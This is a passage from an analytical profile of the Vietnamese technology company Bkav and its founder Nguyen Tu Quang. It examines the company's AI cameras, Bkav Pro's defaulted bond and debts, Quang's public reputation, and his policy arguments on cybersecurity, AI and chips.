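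All of these amounts come from Bkav or Quang. If they cover the same kinds of spending, the company spent about 60 billion dong a year until 2017 and about 110 billion a year after that. Quang said in 2017 that all the money came from network security, and TheLEADER names antivirus sales as the source. But the antivirus division's profit was a little over half of its 105 billion in yearly revenue, which could have paid for the phones only at the earlier rate.

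### Cameras and medical devices

Bkav's AI View surveillance cameras have software that interprets the picture. VietNamNet reported in early 2024 that they can tell strangers from acquaintances and count people. Software of this kind recognises acquaintances by comparing faces with those the owner has registered, but it only has to detect people to count them.

The comparison can run inside the camera, on a computer in the same building or in a distant data centre. In the last case, pictures or data about people's faces leave the premises, which raises a privacy concern. Bkav's product list includes an "AI View Platform" and an "AI View Cloud", with the words "products currently in development" between them. The cloud service may be unfinished, but we can't tell from a list of names where the recognition runs.

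Technology experts told VietNamNet that people use AI cameras mainly in customer service and security, though they were describing the whole market, not Bkav's customers. In November 2020 Bkav announced that it had exported its first AI View cameras to the United States. The evidence for this is the company's own press release, and a first shipment would not show that the cameras kept selling there.

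During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bkav also took on a ventilator project and worked on a device to test for the virus. In June 2021, Quang said people would gargle with salt water and put it in a tube, and the device would shine light through it. A sensor would measure how much of each frequency the liquid absorbed, and AI would use the pattern to give a result in ten seconds. He reported over 90% accuracy in research with the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases, and suggested testing factory workers every morning and isolating those who tested positive.

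That accuracy would have been too low for the purpose. If 10 out of 1,000 workers have the virus and the device is right 90% of the time for both infected and healthy people, it would correctly flag 9 infected workers and wrongly flag 99 healthy ones. So 99 of the 108 people sent into isolation would not have the virus.

### Borrowing and the unpaid bond

Bkav is not listed on a stock exchange, so outsiders see little of its accounts. Its antivirus subsidiary, Bkav Pro, discloses more because it has sold bonds. Bkav JSC, the main company in the group, owned 96% of Bkav Pro when it set up the subsidiary in March 2018, but only about 84% by October.

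On 26 May 2021 Bkav Pro raised 170 billion dong (about 7.4 million dollars) through a three-year bond. Yên Chi reports that the money was for making more AI View cameras, "digital transformation" (software that moves the work of agencies and businesses online) and new Bphones. The bond paid 10.5% interest in the first year, then 4.5 percentage points above the average savings rate at four large banks, with a minimum of 10.5%.

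Bkav Pro paid its interest in full in November 2023 but did not repay the bond when it fell due in May 2024. Holders voted by post that month, and *BKP12101* (2024), a notice from Vietnam's securities depository (VSDC), records a new due date of 26 May 2025 and 11% interest for the extra year. Twelve days before that date, Bkav Pro asked the depository to cancel the scheduled final interest payment. The company promised to contact bondholders itself and pay them by 26 May, according to VSDC's *BKP12101* (2025).

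It did not pay in full, and at the end of June 2026 it still owed 161.8 billion dong in principal and almost 7 billion in interest. In the previous six months it had paid holders 210 million dong of principal and 639 million of interest. By contrast, it cut its bank debt from over 23 billion dong to about 10.6 billion in a year.

The debt to bondholders at the end of June 2026 was probably larger than 169 billion dong. In Bkav Pro's own report, unpaid interest at the start of 2026 is 7.6 billion dong, but in the audited accounts for the same date it is 17.86 billion, according to Index.vn. The difference of about 10 billion is close to the interest due on 162 billion dong at 11% from the due date to the end of 2025, which is 162 × 0.11 × 219/365, or 10.7 billion. The smaller figure therefore seems to leave out interest since the bond fell due. If interest continued at that rate, bondholders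 were owed about 188 billion dong by the end of June.

Bkav Pro's profits are far too small to cover this:

| Period | Profit after tax (billion dong) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.7 |
| 2025 | 4.44 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.18 |

The company probably did better in 2024 than in 2023, although Index.vn describes a steady decline over several years. The company's equity rose by about 43 billion dong between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and only 4.44 billion of that came in 2025. Unless shareholders put money in or took some out, profit in 2024 was about 39 billion dong, which fits the reported fall of nearly 90% in 2025.

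Even these profits may overstate how well the business is doing. Of the 415 billion dong that Bkav JSC owes Bkav Pro, 100 billion is interest. Companies normally record interest as income when they earn it, whether or not the borrower has paid, so some of Bkav Pro's reported profit may be money it has never received. The published figures do not show what Bkav JSC did with the loans, but Bkav JSC makes the Bphone, so some of the money may well have gone into phones.

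The loans also weaken the bondholders' security. The bond is backed by about 11 million shares in Bkav JSC, of which Quang personally pledged almost 4.9 million, and by Bkav Pro's entire stake in Vietnam Digital Transformation Platform. Bondholders who seized the collateral would own parts of two companies that are behind on their debts to Bkav Pro, the second by 18.15 billion dong. Bkav JSC's shares also have no market price.

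Bkav Pro has also missed the deadline on a loan of nearly 33 billion dong from an investment company, Trustlink, according to Báo Mới's *Bkav Pro gắn với ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng* (2026). In June 2026, Dân trí's *Nợ bủa vây hệ sinh thái của ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng* (2026) reported that the group also owed social insurance. Bkav Pro says it has not repaid the bond because it does not have enough money. In September 2026 it was still negotiating with the holders over when it would pay the rest.

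## How is Quang seen in Vietnam, and what does Quang argue in public?

Quang's reputation began to change in 2005, ten years before the Bphone, when Bkav started charging for its antivirus program. While the program was free, people called him the "computer doctor", and in 2003 the magazine eChip gave him the title Information Technology Knight. According to Tư, the nickname "Quảng nổ" came after Bkav started charging. *Nổ* means to explode and, in slang, to boast, so the name is roughly "Quang the boaster".

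Quang tells much the same story in Bkav's *Without prejudice Viet Nam will become a great nation on technology* (2019), the text of his talk on the national television channel VTV1. He says people called him "Explosive Quang" instead of Knight when he began to claim that Vietnamese products could compete with the world's. By his account, this happened before the 2009 decision to make phones.

His critics had some grounds for the nickname. For example, Bkis's announcement about the source of the 2009 attacks and Quang's claims about the "safest" phone and the one "fully made in Việt Nam" were all based on real work but greatly overstated it.

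### The launch of May 2015

The first Bphone launch made the nickname famous. GenK describes the launch as unprecedented in Vietnam, without the usual ribbon-cutting, musical acts or opening speech. Quang said in the VTV1 talk that his much-mocked cries of "incredible" were unscripted and that he had held the feeling back for six years. According to GenK, some people admired him for daring to try, while others criticised his claims as overconfident.

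People also raised doubts about the ringtone and about pictures used at the launch and in advertising. A reporter from the Saigon Businessman newspaper asked Quang about these doubts in an interview that Bkav reposted in June 2015. He replied that the event had involved tens of thousands of tasks, that his staff had done their best and that "Error is a part of life," but he did not say what had gone wrong.

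In the same interview he defended the superlatives. He said that hundreds of engineers had worked on the phone for over four years, and that he could not risk joking because buyers would soon be able to check his claims. That argument is fair for facts such as battery life, but it doesn't work for "masterpiece", which nobody can check. He also pointed to statistics showing that the launch had drawn more comments and emotion on Vietnamese social networks than launches by Apple or Samsung. A good deal of that emotion was laughter, so the numbers measure attention but are weak evidence of approval.

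### The argument about prejudice

After the launch, Quang turned to philosophy and cosmology to work out why so few people believed in the phone. On VTV1, he blamed prejudice. He argued that Vietnamese society assumes an undeveloped country cannot compete with the leading ones, so people dismiss Vietnamese products before judging them. He compared this to the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, which took more than a thousand years to overturn. He said changing the assumption would be a "long-term war", and offered Bkav's previous ten years as proof that it was wrong.

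Prejudice against Vietnamese technology probably played some part, since some people mocked the phone before they could have held one. But in 2010 the same public was buying Bkav's antivirus program at about twice the price of Kaspersky. If Vietnamese buyers were so prejudiced, they should have avoided that too. Prejudice also can't explain the late deliveries.

Quang had given a more balanced explanation in 2015. He told the Saigon Businessman that many Vietnamese products had been made carelessly, to turn a quick profit, and that years of this had lost users' trust. He added that Vietnam had hardly any real market for information technology because few people paid for software, whereas Apple and Google had started out with American customers. In Bkav's *We alone are the winners, but as a whole we lose* (2020), he writes that many Vietnamese people have "inherent weaknesses", meaning that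 they work badly in groups. Careless makers and the small market explain the Bphone's troubles at least as well as prejudice, which he has also blamed.

By June 2026 he was conceding more, telling Thanh Nam that resounding commercial success around the world was still an unsolved problem. But he called the difficulties a necessary part of building advanced technology and said that technology billionaires elsewhere had been through the same. He also said he had put trillions of dong into core technology from his own resources. This account leaves out the bondholders' money, most of which the group still owes.

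### "Vietnam's Steve Jobs"

The press treats Quang more kindly in 2026 than it did in 2015. More than 1.2 million candidates sat the school-leaving exam on his 51st birthday, and the paper included a question about Steve Jobs. The question did not name Quang, but GenK built a profile of him around the coincidence.

GenK traces the label "Vietnam's Steve Jobs" to a 2015 article in the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia about the Bphone launch, before anyone knew how the phone would sell. GenK calls the label a compliment that carries high expectations, and presents Quang's thirty years of work as an attempt to answer the exam question in practice. Tư is less enthusiastic, describing Quang as one of the most debated figures in Vietnamese technology, who has left a mark on the industry but often starts arguments with ambitious statements.

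### Public offices

Quang told Thanh Nam that he has appeared less in the media in recent years because he spends most of his time advising ministries and the government. He holds several positions that let him do this.

His longest-standing post is at the Vietnam Software and IT Services Association (VINASA), the industry's trade body. According to Bkav, he was already a vice president in March 2022, when VINASA set up eight specialised committees and made him chairman of the one for AI development. He still held both posts in mid-2026. Việt Nam News (2026) called him vice chairman in May, and Thanh Nam called him chairman of the AI committee in June.

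The committee planned to help carry out the national AI strategy, train people, form a community of developers and honour good research. By May 2025 its name also included AI ethics, and Quang spoke as its chairman at a Hanoi seminar on using AI. In covering the seminar, VietNamNet also reported on a pilot "flipped classroom", in which students learn about AI at home and present it in class, but did not say whether the committee runs it. None of these accounts mentions a specific course, prize or ethical guideline that the committee has produced.

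In April 2025 the prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, also appointed Quang to a new Policy Advisory Council. According to VietNamNet, its members include former deputy ministers, economists, university presidents and the heads of the technology companies FPT and CMC. The council advises on economic and social policy and can contribute to reports for the Politburo and the National Assembly. It is unclear whether Quang still sits on the council, since one report from June 2026 gives his membership as the "2025 term".

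Quang says the main points he and others put forward are now in Vietnam's laws on science and technology, AI, cybersecurity and digital transformation. He may well have had some influence, given the council's access. But many people advise on a law, and he did not identify any clause that came from him.

### Endpoints and domestic software

On 15 July 2025 Quang told a conference of the National Cybersecurity Association (NCA) that endpoints were the Achilles' heel in many attacks on Vietnamese organisations. VietNamNet identifies him as Bkav's chief executive and does not mention him holding any office in the association.

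The reasoning is that organisations tend to guard their central servers better than their office computers. An attacker who takes over an administrator's computer can steal the passwords on it, sign in to the servers as that administrator and then gain wider permissions. This looks like normal employee activity to anyone monitoring the servers.

Quang gave the attacks on Vietnam Airlines and VNDirect, a stockbroking firm, as examples. At Vietnam Airlines, he said, people saw only the ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. Nobody realised that the hacker had entered administrators' computers three years earlier and had been collecting data ever since. The VNDirect attackers also started from users' computers and gradually gained control of the firm's systems.

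Security specialists widely accept the general point, which doesn't depend on either example. Quang is the only source for the claim of three years at Vietnam Airlines. If he is right, any protection on those computers failed for all that time, but VietNamNet does not report whose software it was.

Quang then complained that many ministries had not properly followed the prime minister's instruction for state agencies to use domestic security products on endpoints. A government has reason to care who makes its antivirus software. The program can read every file on a computer and takes regular updates from its maker, so a hostile maker could use it to spy. Buying from a Vietnamese company reduces the risk of pressure from a foreign government, but not the risk that someone breaks into the maker's systems. Bkav had source code and internal messages stolen in 2021.

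Bkav sells endpoint software to state agencies and would be among the main beneficiaries if ministries obeyed. Quang also wants an "Endpoint Security Alliance", led by the Ministry of Public Security, in which security firms would promote Vietnamese products and help set national standards, and so help decide how their own software is judged. Independent tests would be a better way to judge it. Bkav received a weak protection score from AV-TEST in late 2023, so it was not unreasonable for a ministry to hesitate then. Its much better score in October 2026 strengthens Quang's case.

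He also had a larger ambition: to export security software to developing countries as a "strategic weapon". VietNamNet's article puts Vietnam among 14 countries that have mastered antivirus and endpoint monitoring technology, but doesn't list the others or explain how a country qualifies.

### Attackers with AI

Quang spoke about security again in May 2026 at Biztech, a technology conference that VINASA organised in Ho Chi Minh City. He warned that hackers can use AI to automate attacks, learn and adapt faster, and attack on a much larger scale. He argued that businesses should therefore look for intruders already inside their networks, which specialists call threat hunting, instead of waiting for alarms.

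Speakers at the event cited a report by the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that AI-assisted attacks had risen 89% and that "breakout time" had fallen to 29 minutes. Việt Nam News explains breakout time as the time from first entry to full control of a system, but CrowdStrike normally uses the term more narrowly, for the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. The figure supports Quang's warning about speed under either definition, though CrowdStrike, like Bkav, sells endpoint protection.

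Besides threat hunting, a company needs software that can cut off an infected computer at once. Hunting suits an intruder who stays hidden for years, like the one Quang described at Vietnam Airlines, but hunters will usually be too late to stop one who moves on to other computers within half an hour.

### One engineer, one week

On 24 June 2026, Quang claimed at a conference at the Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics that one Bkav engineer using AI had done in a week what would have taken ten engineers eight months. According to GenK, the cost fell from more than 3 billion dong to under 3 million (roughly 115 dollars).

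The claimed savings in time and money don't quite match. Ten engineers working for eight months is 80 engineer-months, or about 347 weeks of work, so the engineer was about 350 times as productive, but the cost fell about a thousandfold. At 3 billion dong for 80 engineer-months, an engineer costs 37.5 million a month, or nearly 9 million a week. The 3 million dong therefore cannot include the engineer's pay at the same rate, and may cover only the AI. A 350-fold gain is possible on one well-chosen task, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the company's average.

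Quang used the example to make an argument from Karl Marx, as Trương (2026) describes in *CEO Nguyễn Tử Quảng*. Marx held that when the "forces of production" (workers, tools and technology) outgrow the "relations of production" (who owns what and who gets the proceeds), society has to adjust. Quang says AI has brought this about. It ought to free people from hard labour, yet many countries see layoffs, which he blames on the old economic relations, not AI itself.

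Quang's remedy is "socialised surplus value", under which markets would go on producing as much wealth as they can and the state would turn part of it into welfare and investment in people. He calls the whole system a "socialist free market". The distinction between AI and the relations around it is useful because the same technology can shorten everyone's working week or put half the staff out of work, depending on who decides how to use it. But knowing which is to blame does little for a worker who loses a job this year, and the remedy depends on whether the state can tax the gains, some of which will go to companies abroad.

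Quang applies his other Marxist term, "digital rent", to foreign companies. Businesses have to go through Apple's App Store or Google Play to reach smartphone users, and he likens the stores' fees to the monopoly rent that Marx said landowners could charge. He treats this as a question of national sovereignty as well as money.

### What technology firms lack

In July 2026 Quang put forward ten proposals on "strategic technologies", the fields in which the government wants Vietnam to be self-reliant. According to *Ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng đề xuất 10 giải pháp*, published on VnReview, a site that Bkav runs, their premise is that Vietnamese firms can do research and master technology but lack finance, a suitable legal framework and a sufficiently open market. The government can change these conditions, whereas on television in 2019 he had blamed prejudice, which the public has to get over.

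Others in the industry support part of Quang's argument. At the May 2025 seminar, the head of a software company said that a public-sector AI project could take three months to carry out but require six months of paperwork. Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc's *Tự chủ công nghệ chiến lược và bài toán đồng bộ* (2026) reports that 75.8% of the money for approved projects comes from outside the state budget, so companies do carry most of the cost.

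The same newspaper reports that domestic firms have mastered about 85% of the core technology for 5G networks, 70% for drones and 65% for AI cameras, which Bkav makes. It is hard to know what 65% of a camera's technology means, but taken at face value, the figures suggest that a lack of ability is still part of the problem. Bkav also has a clear interest in easier finance, since its antivirus subsidiary says it lacks the money to repay its bond, but that record is a reason for lenders to be careful.

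### "All-in" on AI

Quang gave his most recent advice on 30 November 2026, at a conference where the Communist Party's policy and strategy commission gathered opinions on national self-reliance and productivity. He said Vietnam should go "all-in" on AI by applying it across the economy. Phan reports that he compared chips and hardware to the picks and shovels of a gold rush and advised against spreading resources over them. He wanted priority given to fields where Vietnam depends on imports.

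There is a good case for this. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and employs relatively few people, while almost any business can use AI. The strategy also suits Bkav, which sells AI cameras and office software and makes no chips. In May 2025 Quang had suggested that the state subsidise companies that adopt AI. He said that Singapore pays 70% of the cost and Japan pays half. He reckoned that Vietnam's million or so businesses would make a substantial market. Even if each business spent only 10 million dong, paying half would cost the state 5 trillion dong.

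His advice on chips had sounded very different two years earlier. In Ngo and Thuy Dieu's August 2024 interview, *Opportunity knocks*, he said that Vietnam must do everything it could to attract TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and "must mobilize all its resources" to show that it could support the company. He thought political stability and neutrality would matter more than subsidies.

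Quang already preferred software to hardware in 2024. He worried that Vietnam was training thousands of chip designers whom generative AI might replace, and he wanted foreign companies to build up the electronics sector while Vietnam mastered software itself. He said that hardware companies take decades to build, while software companies take about one decade. But his view of a chip factory changed. He first saw it as a rare opportunity that deserved every effort, and later as one of the things that would distract the country from AI.

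#### The comparison with South Korea

In the November speech, Quang supported his argument with the example of South Korea, which he said had used the Internet wave after 1997 to become a power. In the earlier VTV1 talk, he had said that South Korea took no part in the first two industrial revolutions, mechanisation and electrification, and started with the third, computers and the Internet. He concluded that a country can skip stages and that Vietnam had 15–20 years to do so.

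South Korea did invest heavily in broadband after the 1997 financial crisis, and had some of the world's best connections within a few years, but it was already an industrial country. It had built up steel, shipbuilding and chemicals in the 1970s and sold cars to Americans in the 1980s. Those are industries of the second industrial revolution, so Korea went through that stage late and fast rather than skipping it. It joined the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, in 1996, and Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips before the Internet wave began. Korea grew rich in large part by selling picks and shovels such as these chips, so it is a strange model for a country that is supposed to leave them to others.

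#### Vietnamese researchers in generative AI

He also said in November that Vietnamese people had helped develop three of the four important technologies behind generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content. In May 2025 he had said two of the four, describing them as the "foundational models behind ChatGPT". He named two researchers then, whom VietNamNet calls Le Minh Thang and Le Viet Quoc. The first is presumably Luong Minh Thang, known in English as Thang Luong.

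Le co-wrote a 2014 paper at Google on using neural networks to turn one sequence of words into another, and Luong co-wrote a 2015 paper at Stanford on "attention", which lets a network give more weight to the relevant words. Later language models built on this line of work. But neither report of Quang's remarks lists the four technologies or explains how two became three, so readers can't check the count. The count is generous in any case, because dozens of people worked on each of these advances and several countries could make a similar claim.

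Quang acknowledged that most of these experts work in the United States. He said in 2025 that many wanted to come home, and they would be a great help if they did. Until then, their success is better evidence of what Vietnamese researchers can do with American laboratories and money than of what Vietnam can do now.

#### Whose AI?

In the weeks before the speech, officials had instead stressed the need for domestic AI. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung said that Vietnam needed AI products under its own control and should not depend on platforms that are hard to control, as reported by Tạ (2026) in *Phó Thủ tướng Hồ Quốc Dũng*. Tran Anh Tu, of the Ministry of Science and Technology, argued that Vietnam had to build a domestic AI industry as it adopted AI. According to Ngô (2026), in *Chuyển đổi AI quốc gia phải gắn với phát triển năng lực*, user demand gives Vietnamese companies the chance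 to improve their products, and having the technology at home lets the country keep developing it.

Quang would probably agree with much of this. At the launch of the Au Lac AI Alliance, which aims to build AI with a Vietnamese character, he called AI a once-in-a-thousand-years chance for the country, according to Nguyễn's *CEO Nguyễn Tử Quảng*. The quickest way to apply AI across an economy is to rent American or Chinese models, but a factory that reorganises its work around one becomes more dependent on foreign technology as well as more productive. His answer in May 2025 was that Vietnam could build its own DeepSeek or GPT if the government helped, partly through a public centre where small companies could share computing power. The centre would need many chips, but Vietnam could buy them without learning to make them.
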